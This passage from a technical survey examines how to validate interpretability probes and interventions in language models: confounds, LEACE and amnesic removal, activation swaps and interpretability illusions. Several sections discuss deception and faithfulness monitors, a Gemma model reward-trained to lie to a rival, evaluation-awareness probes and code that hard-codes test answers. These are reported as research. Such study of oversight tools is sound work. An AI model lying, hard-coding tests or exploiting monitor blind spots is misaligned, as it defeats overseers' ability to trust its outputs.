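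Next they replaced the layer-20 activation from just before the model named one candidate with the activation from just before it named a second. The model then named the second candidate in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no intervention.

The effect on the next mention is roughly what we'd expect, since the whole activation just before a name has to contain what the model needs to write that name. The final answer hardly changed, which is more interesting because it suggests that the next mention can change without affecting the decision. However, the researchers designed this experiment after the steering had failed, and they hadn't specified how small an effect would count as none.

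#### What remains of the two papers

Boppana and colleagues' measurements hold up. On easy questions, a probe or a forced answer can reveal a large model's final answer long before the text does. Cox and colleagues decoded answers before any reasoning. The measurements don't establish that the model has committed to the answer and is pretending otherwise. Han and colleagues show that an answer probe's score needs a second target for comparison, at least near the names of options. But their result on Qwen3-8B also shows that upcoming mentions of an option don't explain early decoding in general.

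The same check would be useful for Mehrafarin and Konstas' linear probes. The probes predicted whether inserting an activation into a run without reasoning would make the model answer correctly, with an average AUROC of 0.84 in Llama-3.1-8B. An activation from just before the model writes the right answer in its chain of thought would probably have this effect, so part of that score might come from the probes detecting that the model is about to write the answer.

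Researchers already use these probes to train models, so it matters which property the probes track. *Drop the Act* uses a probe trained on forced answers as a filter in reinforcement learning. On programming problems, a language-model judge without access to the probe's scores rated 73% of the resulting chains of thought faithful, up from 49%. If such a probe partly detects another property, training will act on that property too.

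### Probes that detect the format

Examples with the same label often share a layout or source. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B's activations to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive problems (abduction is inference to the best explanation). The best probe was 100% accurate, but each type of problem came from a different dataset, so the probe might have recognised the dataset instead. For instance, the abductive problems had two answer options and the others had four.

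The researchers then used regression to remove whatever they could predict from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance, and they concluded that the format explained the entire difference.

That result was inevitable because each class comes from its own dataset, so subtracting each dataset's average also removes the average difference between the classes. Suppose each activation is a single number, and the deductive problems give 4 and 6 while the inductive ones give 0 and 2. Subtracting the averages, 5 and 1, leaves −1 and 1 in both classes, and a linear probe can no longer separate them. The same would happen if the original difference were entirely due to reasoning.

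Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove genuine signal, and suggest repeating the test without removing the dataset. Their other evidence is limited. Steering towards another reasoning type corrected 40% of the wrong answers they tried, compared with 32% for random directions, but they used at most 15 problems. The experiment shows that when reasoning type and format always go together, a perfect score doesn't establish which one the probe detected, but it doesn't show that the probe detected only format.

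A better approach is to vary the format independently of the label. Researchers often train probes for evaluation awareness (whether a model recognises that it is being tested) by contrasting benchmark questions with ordinary chat, but these also differ in layout. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) rewrote prompts to control for this and found signs that linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded mainly to layout. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reported that a paired design that separated format from context recovered a signal of context. So a confounded probe doesn't prove that the property is absent, and better training examples may reveal it.

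### When two properties have the same labels

Sometimes the rival property is as important as the intended one. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game in which a model's prompt states that a flag is 0 or 1. The model should tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival:

| Who asks | True value | Answer the game requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
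| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies gets the same labels as a probe for the required answer, so we can't tell from the training data whether it has learned to detect the truth or the required answer.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time. On rival trials, the ally-trained truth probe had an AUROC of 0.006, which means it ranked almost every pair backwards. Since the true answer and the required answer have opposite labels on these trials, the same probe has an AUROC of 1 − 0.006 = 0.994 for the required answer. An overseer might take the low score as a sign that the model had learned to hide the truth, when the probe could be reading the required answer.

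Probes trained on both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 for the truth, so the true value was still decodable. But these probes had about twice as many training examples, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data rather than from separating the labels. The probes may also have read a copy of the flag from the model's prompt. In another version of the game, an instructed Gemma model had to infer the value by comparing two quantities. The probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which suggests that copying isn't the whole explanation. But no model in this version lied reliably.

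Ordinary validation doesn't detect the problem. Jayabahu trained two probes that differed only in the wording of their training prompts. For one set of instructions to Llama-3.1-8B, both were 100% accurate on held-out ally conversations, but on the same rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.986 for the truth and the other had 0.080.

Jayabahu also tested whether the decoded truth affects the models' answers. In the reward-trained Gemma, adding the direction from a probe trained on both groups to the activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In the instructed Gemma, the direction from the ally-trained probe changed behaviour more, although that probe was worse at detecting truth. These interventions pushed every trial the same way, so even a large effect might come from a bias towards one answer rather than from the model using the truth.

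In hint experiments like Mirtaheri and Belkin's, "followed the hint" and "answered wrongly" can describe almost the same set of cases. To separate them, researchers need cases where a hint led the model to a right answer it wouldn't otherwise have given, and cases where the model was wrong without a hint.

### Harmless text that resembles deception

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two deception probes on text that was false or misleading but not meant to deceive anyone, so every flag was a false positive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained both probes on Llama-3.3-70B, one using instructions to complete facts honestly or deceptively and the other using role-play in which a character has a reason to lie. In the test examples, the model was sarcastic, played a game of giving only wrong answers, or recited a line as an actor in rehearsal.

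Both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of the sarcastic answers, the wrong-answer games and the recitals. But they flagged fewer than 36% of the model's translations and paraphrases of someone else's deceptive line, so deceptive content alone didn't always trigger them. They also flagged fewer than 36% of the answers given in the character of an alien, but some of those answers may have been true. In one published example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country.

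The probes' results differed most on answers given in the character of a medieval peasant. The probe trained on role-play flagged 96% of them, and the one trained on facts flagged 4%. Both were labelled "deception" probes, but they had evidently learned different things from their training data. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the probes respond to role-play, falsehood or deception as a topic, and caution that the result may not apply to other probes or models.

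A detector with a high false positive rate can still be useful. If a system's users rarely ask for sarcasm or play-acting, human reviewers can dismiss the few false alarms. Automatically blocking the answers it flags would be harder to justify, because some of them would be harmless. For a faithfulness detector, the corresponding test cases would include honest mistakes, reasoning that openly acknowledges using a hint, and chains of thought that mention a hint and then reject it.

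## Removing the decoded information

Even if a probe passes these controls, the model may not use the property the probe detects. One way to test this is to delete the decoded information from the activations, let the model continue, and see whether its behaviour changes. If it doesn't change, the model apparently didn't need the information at that point.

Some decodable properties are likely to be unnecessary. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs of past-tense sentences. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. Yet probes could tell past from present tense in other sentences with up to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They did about as well on networks trained with mixed tenses. Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors.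 When the networks learned their word vectors from scratch, accuracy fell to between 61% and 64% for both kinds of training. In an artificial task, a network also encoded whether a string contained a letter that the researchers had inserted at random.

### Projecting out a direction

A linear probe detects a property along one direction, given by its weights w. Dividing w by its length gives a direction u of length 1. Removal subtracts the part of the activation that lies along u:

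h' = h − (h·u)u

If an activation is h = (3, 1) and the probe's unit direction is u = (0.6, 0.8), then h·u = 2.6. Removing the component along u gives h' = h − 2.6u = (1.44, −1.08). Every activation edited this way has h'·u = 0, so the original probe now gives them all the same score.

After researchers remove one probe's direction, a new probe may still find the property along another. Iterative nullspace projection addresses this by training a probe, projecting out its direction, and repeating on what remains until no new linear probe does better than guessing the most common label. This can take dozens of rounds and delete hundreds of directions, some of which may have little to do with the property.

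*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repetition with a formula. It proves that linear probes, trained in the usual way, can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the property. Removal therefore only has to make the averages equal. For a property with two values, the method works as follows:

1. Rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction.
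2. Let u point from one group's average to the other's, and let m be the overall average.
3. Compute h' = h − ((h − m)·u)u, which sets the component along u to its average value.
4. Undo the rescaling.

Of all the linear edits that equalise the averages, this one changes the activations least.

But making the averages equal doesn't remove all the information. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative when measured by AUROC. Suppose the positive examples score 1, 1, 1 and −3, and the negative ones all score 0. Both groups average 0, but a positive outranks a negative in three pairs out of four, so the AUROC is 0.75. Nonlinear information can survive too. If one group's activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the other's are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both averages are (0, 0), but the product of the two numbers is always 1 in the first group and −1 in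 the second. A language model's later layers are nonlinear, so they might be able to compute something similar.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used iterated projection to test which grammatical properties BERT needs. BERT is an early Google language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They removed six properties from its final activations, one at a time, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, because in this version of the test it could see the word it had to predict. As a control, they removed as many random directions as they had removed for each property.

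| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (most common label) | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
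| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94% | 94% |

Removing the part-of-speech directions from BERT damaged its word predictions far more than removing random directions did, so the model was using something in them. Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them did no harm. The evidence for grammatical relations is weak, although Elazar and colleagues count them among the properties that matter. Removing them took out 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and the model could hardly predict words after losing that many random directions either.

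Another control tested whether removal had also deleted other information. The researchers gave the correct labels back to the model alongside the edited activations and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered to at least 92% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%, evidently because removal had deleted more than the labels.

The result for phrase boundaries applies only to the final layer. In a harder version of the test, where the word was masked in BERT's input, removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers reduced accuracy. A null result at one layer therefore does not rule out that the model used the information earlier.

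A property removed from one layer may also be recoverable from later layers. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any of the first seven layers, in the easier version of the test, probes on later layers recovered most of it, with accuracy only about 6 to 13 percentage points below normal. *LEACE* therefore introduces a procedure for removing a property from every layer in turn. Doing this for parts of speech raised LLaMA 7B's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder removal method raised it to 3.24, so a researcher who used only that method would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

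The choice of removal method can also change the layer at which a property seems to matter most. When *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, iterated projection deleted 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6. The closed-form method deleted 17 and had its largest effect at layer 11.

### Two errors in the toy network

Removal can mislead even in the two-unit network described earlier, where both units equal the input z and the output is h1. A probe trained on both units may well give them equal weights, so that its direction is u = (1, 1)/√2. Then h·u = √2·z and (h·u)u = (z, z), so subtracting this projection from h leaves (0, 0) and changes the output from z to 0. It would be correct to conclude that the network uses z, but not that it uses both units, because h2 has no outgoing connections.

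This error becomes serious if the units stand for different things. Suppose h1 records that a prompt is long, h2 records that a reply is dishonest, and the two always coincide in the researcher's examples. Removing the probe's "dishonesty" direction changes the output, but only because it also removes information about prompt length.

The opposite error is possible if we rewire the network so that the output is sign(h1 + h2), which is +1 for a positive sum, −1 for a negative sum and 0 for a sum of zero:

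| Intervention, with z = +1 | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Set h1 to 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Set h2 to 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network uses both units, and either one is enough to produce the right answer. Someone who removed them one at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that the network uses neither.

### Copies, backups and counterweights

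Language models can store the same information more than once. In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022), Tucker, Eisape and colleagues split BERT's activations in half and estimated how much each half revealed about a word's position in the sentence's grammatical tree. In a version of BERT trained to answer questions, each half carried nearly as much of this information as the whole activation (about 2.7 and 2.8 nats for the halves, and 2.8 for the whole; a nat is a unit of information, like the bit).

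A probe can succeed without using every copy of the information, so an intervention based on the probe may change one copy while the model relies on another. To prevent this, Tucker and colleagues hid a random part of the activation from the probe at each training step, which forced it to draw on all the copies. Earlier researchers had edited grammatical information in the question-answering model and found no sign that the model used it, but edits guided by the new probes clearly changed its answers. The same method showed no effect in two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. This null result is more convincing than the earlier one because the new probes were more likely to find every copy.

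Later components can also make up for a removal, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers, which carry information from one token position to another, and found that another attention layer compensated. This resembles the compensation that followed some of the silencing experiments in monkeys, but it happens within a single run of the model, with no learning. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair in many attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) in models' later layers, although the repair was usually incomplete.

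Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, show how backup components can hide the effect of a removal in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads contribute much to this prediction, but removing them changed the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads took over. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The paper also proves that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in the intact model. To find backups, Gong and colleagues remove the main heads first, then look for components whose removal matters more than it did in the intact model. This method identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.94, against 0.67 for the best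 method that examined only the intact model.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that many apparent backups are counterweights, which oppose a signal whenever it is present and stop when it disappears. Suppose one neuron adds 10 to the score for "True", and a later neuron responds by subtracting 4. Deleting the first neuron also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 6 instead of 10. The later neuron is following the same rule as before, even though it seems to have started compensating for the deletion.

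Researchers studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers gradually varied the signal in these neurons and measured how 81 later components responded. Of these, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, rather than only after it had fallen past some level. Among those 68 components, 52 counteracted the signal and 16 reinforced it.

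If a counterweight keeps the change after removal small, the change correctly measures the component's net influence. If a backup keeps it small, the change understates how much the component contributes in the intact model.

Ahmad and colleagues also show that setting a value to zero is not a neutral way to delete it. Suppose a neuron's value is 6 for the true version of a statement and 4 for the false version. The neutral value is 5, and each version is 1 away from it. Zero is 5 away on the "false" side, so zeroing the neuron gives the model a signal of falsehood five times as strong as the usual one. The simple projection above has the same risk because it sets the component along u to zero. Setting the component to its average, as *LEACE* does, is usually safer, though the average over a whole dataset may not be neutral for a particular prompt.

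### A network whose mechanism is known

In a large model, it is hard to tell a true null result from a failed removal, because nobody knows the right answer. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, chose a task where the correct procedure is known. They trained small two-layer networks on sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To choose a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent unclosed opening bracket. The trained networks matched between 98% and 100% of brackets at least ten positions apart.

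The researchers probed for the identity of that opening bracket and for two properties that the task doesn't strictly require, depth and distance. Depth is the number of brackets currently open, and distance is how far apart two brackets are in the tree of nested pairs. A probe identified the opening bracket perfectly. Probes decoded depth moderately well, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true values, and distance only weakly, with a correlation of 0.35.

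Removing the depth direction didn't reduce accuracy in the harder versions of the task, and neither did removing the two main distance directions. The researchers then blocked attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket, so that the networks could not copy information along that link. Accuracy fell by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random link. They concluded that the networks depend on the link between matching brackets and not on the decoded depth and distance directions.

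The first half of that conclusion is secure, but the second is less so, because the researchers tested the properties in different ways. Projecting out the direction for the opening bracket's identity, as they had done for depth and distance, had a much smaller effect than blocking the link. This kind of projection can therefore have little effect even when the network uses the property. The probes also came from the last layer's activations, after attention had fetched the opening bracket, so removing depth or distance there cannot show whether the network used them to find it.

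A further experiment suggests that the model may use the decoded information. Attention compares two vectors to decide which earlier token to copy from, and Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from those vectors. The share of attention on the right bracket, normally about 98%, fell by 78 to 89 percentage points. They accept that attention probably uses the decoded information. However, they don't report the same test with random directions, and removing random directions can do a lot of damage in this network. Removing two from the activations lowered accuracy by about 20 points, although removing the two distance directions had not lowered it at all.

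The researchers repeated the study with sentences in which a verb had to agree with its subject. In three of four networks, blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also carried the subject's number through the first layer, and accuracy collapsed only when they blocked both routes.

### Which parts of a truth probe matter

Tiwari and colleagues designed their experiment on Gemma, described in the first section, to find out which parts of a truth direction affect the model's answers. Earlier researchers had already changed models' answers by intervening on truth directions. In the Gemma experiment, the probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, and projecting out its whole direction flipped the model's answer on 18% of statements.

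The researchers used the sparse autoencoder to remove those parts separately. Removing the features shared by the probe and the model flipped far more answers than removing the probe-only ones. But the researchers had selected the shared features partly for their influence on the answer, which gave those features an advantage. When they selected features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller, with 12.2% of answers flipped for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones.

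The researchers had ranked the probe's features by how closely each lined up with the probe's weights, which ignores how active a feature is. A feature that lines up closely but is rarely active contributes little to the probe's score. When they instead chose the 16 features that contributed most to the score, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction did. Removing 16 shared features flipped 12.1%. This selection used no information about which features influence the answer, so what the probe detected was a better guide to what the model used than the title *Decodability is Not Causality* suggests, although the probe's weights alone were a poor guide.

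The flip rate rose to 31% when the researchers removed 96 shared features, but fell to 10% when they removed all 126. The last 30 features pushed the answer the other way, so removing them cancelled part of the earlier effect. Removing many features can therefore change little overall even when some of them have sizeable effects in opposite directions.

The method also requires the autoencoder to preserve what the probe detects. Tiwari and colleagues tried the method on a probe for code that cheats by hard-coding the answers to visible tests, and found that the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations kept only 26% of the probe's score. Removing the 50 features that best explained the score changed 33% of the probe's predictions on the reconstructed activations but only 2% on the original ones. They rightly drew no conclusion about what that model uses.

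### Measuring completeness and selectivity

A removal's effect on behaviour tells us little unless the removal deletes all of the target information and leaves other information alone. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) calls these requirements completeness and selectivity. If some of the target information remains, the model may still use it and behave as before, so the property can look unused. If the removal also damages other information, behaviour may change even when the model doesn't use the property.

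To measure both, they train separate validation probes on examples that were not used to design the removal. They also balance these examples so that the target property and the other properties vary independently. Otherwise, a probe for one property might partly detect another.

After a perfect removal, the validation probe for the target should give every value the same probability. For a property with two values,

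completeness = 1 − 2d

where d is the distance between the probe's actual probabilities and an even split. For two values, d is simply the difference in the probability of either one. If the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.9, d is 0.4 and completeness is 0.2.

Selectivity compares a validation probe for another property before and after the removal:

selectivity = 1 − d/d_max

Now d is the change in that probe's probabilities and d_max is the largest change possible. If the probe's prediction moves from 0.8 to 0.6, d is 0.2 and d_max is 0.8, so selectivity is 0.75. Canby and colleagues combine the two scores in a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low and would be about 0.32 here.

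The study tested six methods on BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs. The target property was the grammatical number of the subject, and the other property was the grammatical number of a different noun next to the verb. Some methods were meant to delete the subject's number, and others to reverse it. The table shows four of the six methods, each applied at the final layer and at the strength that gave it the best combined score.

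| Method | Aim | Completeness | Selectivity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated projection | Delete | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE, a related linear method | Delete | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep, a linear edit | Reverse | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM, a nonlinear edit | Reverse | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Iterated projection is meant to remove a property, and AlterRep is meant to change its value. They use the same classifiers, so the large difference between their scores comes from this difference in purpose. No method did well at every layer. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but compares only methods that change a property's value.

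The low completeness scores may be partly due to the validation probes. An English subject is either singular or plural, so no real sentence produces an activation with the number information removed. The probes were not trained on such activations, so their predictions on them may not be meaningful. Canby and colleagues think this problem affects deletion in general. The model's later layers were not trained on such activations either, so their response may be just as hard to interpret.

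Mirtaheri and Belkin's probe detects answers that switched to match a hint. A removal test for a probe like this would need validation probes for the hint's influence and for whatever tends to accompany it, such as a wrong answer or the option the model is about to name. If removal is complete and selective, and the model uses the information, it should go back to the answer it gives without the hint. A different answer alone would not be enough. Unlike with grammatical number, researchers can compare the edited activations with real ones that lack the hint's influence, which the model produces when it receives the same question with no hint.

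## Swapping internal states between runs

Removal predicts only that the model will do worse without the deleted information, and it often leaves an activation that no real input would produce. A swap replaces an activation with one that the model itself produced on a different input. The researcher can then predict which new answer should appear. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the procedure with an example about landmarks:

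1. Run the model on a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save an activation.
2. Run it on a base prompt, "The Colosseum is in", but put the saved activation in the same place.
3. Let the later layers continue, and check whether the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

Damaging the activation could easily stop the model from answering "Rome", but would be very unlikely to make it answer "Paris". If the model does answer "Paris", the saved activation carried something that later layers use to choose the city.

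A whole activation carries a lot of other information too. To swap only what lies along one direction u of length 1, such as a probe's, researchers compute

h' = h_base + (h_source·u − h_base·u)u

The edited activation takes its component along u from the source run and the rest from the base run, so the probe gives it the same score as the source activation.

### Causal abstraction

To test whether an activation plays a particular role, researchers first have to specify that role. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) provides a formal standard. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm for the behaviour and assigns each of its variables to a part of the network. The algorithm is a faithful account of the network if changing a variable always has the same result as changing the corresponding part of the network.

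Suppose we think that a model answers hinted questions with three variables: its own answer, the hinted option, and whether to follow the hint. It outputs the hinted option if it follows the hint and its own answer if it doesn't. We then swap only the activation that supposedly stands for "follow the hint":

| Run | Own answer | Hint | Follow the hint? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A | B | No | A |
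| Source | D | C | Yes | C |
| Base, with "follow the hint" from the source | A | B | Yes | B |

If the algorithm is right, the model should answer B, which neither original run produced. If it answers C, the activation probably carried the source run's answer rather than a decision to follow hints. If it still answers A, either the model doesn't use the activation in this way or another copy of the information outweighed the swapped one. Removing the activation could not separate these possibilities as clearly. The algorithm could also be wrong if the hint steers the reasoning step by step.

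The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. There are normally too many pairs of inputs to test them all, so researchers test a sample, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes. The sample should consist of pairs for which the algorithm predicts a change, because swapping a unit the network doesn't use never changes the output and so matches every prediction of no change. Dalton's experiment on carries used only such pairs, and the network never gave the predicted answer.

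### Where an image model keeps its count

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* compared probes with swaps layer by layer in a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, CLS, gathers information from the patches, and the model normally uses it to produce its answer. The researchers trained a twelve-layer model to count up to ten black shapes, and it made no errors on the test images.

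In their main example, one image contains a square and a rectangle, and the other contains only the square. In the early layers, swapping the rectangle's token with the corresponding empty patch changed the count, as one would expect. The later layers were more surprising:

| Token swapped | Layers | Accuracy of the probe for the count | Effect on the model's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Middle | Low | Changes to the source's count |
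| Square | Final | Above 90% | None |
| CLS | Middle | Above 90% | None |
| CLS | Final | Above 90% | Changes to the source's count |

Both images have the square in the same place, so swapping its token doesn't add or remove a shape. In the middle layers, that token must also contain information about the rest of the image, but apparently not the full count. When the source image had three shapes and the base had only the rectangle, swapping the rectangle's token raised the count from 1 to 2 but never to 3. The probe may have done badly because the token contained something related to the total, such as a partial count. The researchers tested twenty pairs of images and report that the pattern held generally.

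If the answer comes from the CLS token, the model doesn't use the other tokens after the last layer, however much information they contain. This would explain why the square has no influence in the final layers. It is harder to explain why the CLS token has no influence in the middle layers. The researchers suggest that later layers are still adding information from the patches to it, which would override the swap.

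A language model's last-layer activation at one token determines the probabilities for the next token, but computation at later tokens cannot use it directly. A probe might decode unfaithfulness from this activation midway through the reasoning, but the activation can influence the final answer only through the next token the model writes.

### Swapping along a probe's direction

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) swapped internal states along the directions that probes found, on 29 tasks that were mostly about grammar. For example, the base text "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", while the source text has "authors" instead of "author" and should continue with "are". In Pythia-6.9B, the largest model they tested, these swaps multiplied the odds of the source's word against the base's by about 30 on average, at the most effective position in each layer.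 Swaps along random directions had almost no effect. So the directions that probes find can affect a model's predictions.

Arora and colleagues also tested distributed alignment search, which keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a direction so that swapping along it produces the predicted outputs as often as possible. Its effect on the odds was hundreds of times larger than the probe's, but this method can also make a model produce arbitrary outputs. As a control, they trained directions to produce "dog" and "give" in place of the proper continuations. After they subtracted the effect on this control task, the probes' directions did better than the search's directions in the six largest of nine models. The search's directions also had an effect in a model that had not yet learned anything.

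### A swap that creates a new route

Makelov and colleagues explain how a swap can succeed along a direction that the model doesn't normally use. In a new example, a network has two internal units, h = (h1, h2). Unit h1 is +1 or −1 and tracks a property, but it doesn't affect the output. The output equals h2, which is always 0 on real inputs.

Next we swap the component along u = (1, 1)/√2 from a source with h = (1, 0) into a base with h = (−1, 0). The components along u are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the difference is √2. Adding √2·u = (1, 1) to the base gives (0, 1), and the output moves from 0 to 1. Swapping the whole state would give (1, 0) and leave the output at 0. The swap along u turns a difference in h1, which does not affect the output, into a value of h2 that no real input produces.

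A probe could easily have this direction. Because h2 is always 0, its weight never affects the score, so weights of (1, 1) separate the two cases exactly as well as (1, 0).

Makelov and colleagues' own example has a third unit that carries the real signal. An input x produces h = (x, 0, x), and the output is 2·h2 + h3, which equals x. With a source input of 1 and a base input of −1, the swaps give these results:

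| What is swapped | Internal units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| h3 | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |
| h1 and h2 completely | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |

Someone who looked only at the output could not distinguish the swap of h3 from the swap along the false direction.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, with the kind of sentence about Mary and John that Gong and colleagues used. To choose "Mary", the model partly relies on which name came first. The researchers swapped activations between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. This swap should make the model prefer "John". They did this inside one feed-forward layer, which earlier work had found to contribute very little, and in the residual stream, the main activation that every layer adds to. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name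 disappeared. A figure above 100% means the average preference reversed.

| What is swapped | Inside the feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| A trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The part of that direction that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot by itself change the layer's output, and swapping the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. Such layers have many directions that don't affect the output. This one has 3,072 internal units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on the output. The researchers could find an even more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

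All three swaps worked in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues consider swaps there less prone to this error because everything that earlier layers have computed at a token has to pass through the residual stream activation at that token.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the feed-forward result an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see such results as facts about how a network spreads information over many units, and think interpretability methods should be able to discover them.

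Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for an illusion rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, h3 carries the real signal, but part of its direction has no effect on the output. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping h3 gives an output of 5. Swapping only the part that affects the output gives 1.8, so the genuine direction also looks like an illusion.

This counterexample depends on a choice of scale. The part of h3 that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter than 1. If we stretch it to length 1, as the definition of a swap along a direction requires, the output is 5 and h3 passes the test. But the false direction passes too, because the network's output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1). So the test can't distinguish genuine directions from false ones in the toy network, although it gave very different results for the two places in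 GPT-2.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. Swapping along the feed-forward direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A large percentage fall in preference can also mean very little. If the model's probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model loses about half of its preference but gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one answer, so three with effects this large could together reverse it.

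In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts to make GPT-2 XL give the wrong city for a landmark. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained this way may only return the source's answer. They recommend training on many examples and testing on others, as Makelov and colleagues did in the experiment with names.

For someone judging a probe, the name matters less than whether the route operates in ordinary runs. If it doesn't, swapping states along the direction shows a way to control the model but not how the model reached its answer.

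### How often swaps go wrong

Swaps often produce internal states unlike those that natural inputs produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They found such departures with several common intervention methods. A departure is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can mislead if it activates a pathway that natural inputs don't use. They add that the harm depends on the claim being tested, since an unnatural pathway may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether a direction can control the model.

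In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers can detect the harmful cases. They planted hidden routes in four language models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The routes stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models' normal answers didn't change. Liu and Chen then switched a route off to see which swaps had depended on it.

On a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", between 81% and 100% of successful swaps along trained directions got most of their effect from the planted route, for three of the four kinds of route. Checking whether the swapped activation looked natural didn't help identify these swaps, because they tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were.

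A test that used later layers worked better. Liu and Chen reran each swap while keeping later neurons within their range in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This identified the false successes for the same three kinds of route with AUROCs between 0.82 and 1.00. It often failed for the fourth kind, where each neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination of their values was unusual.

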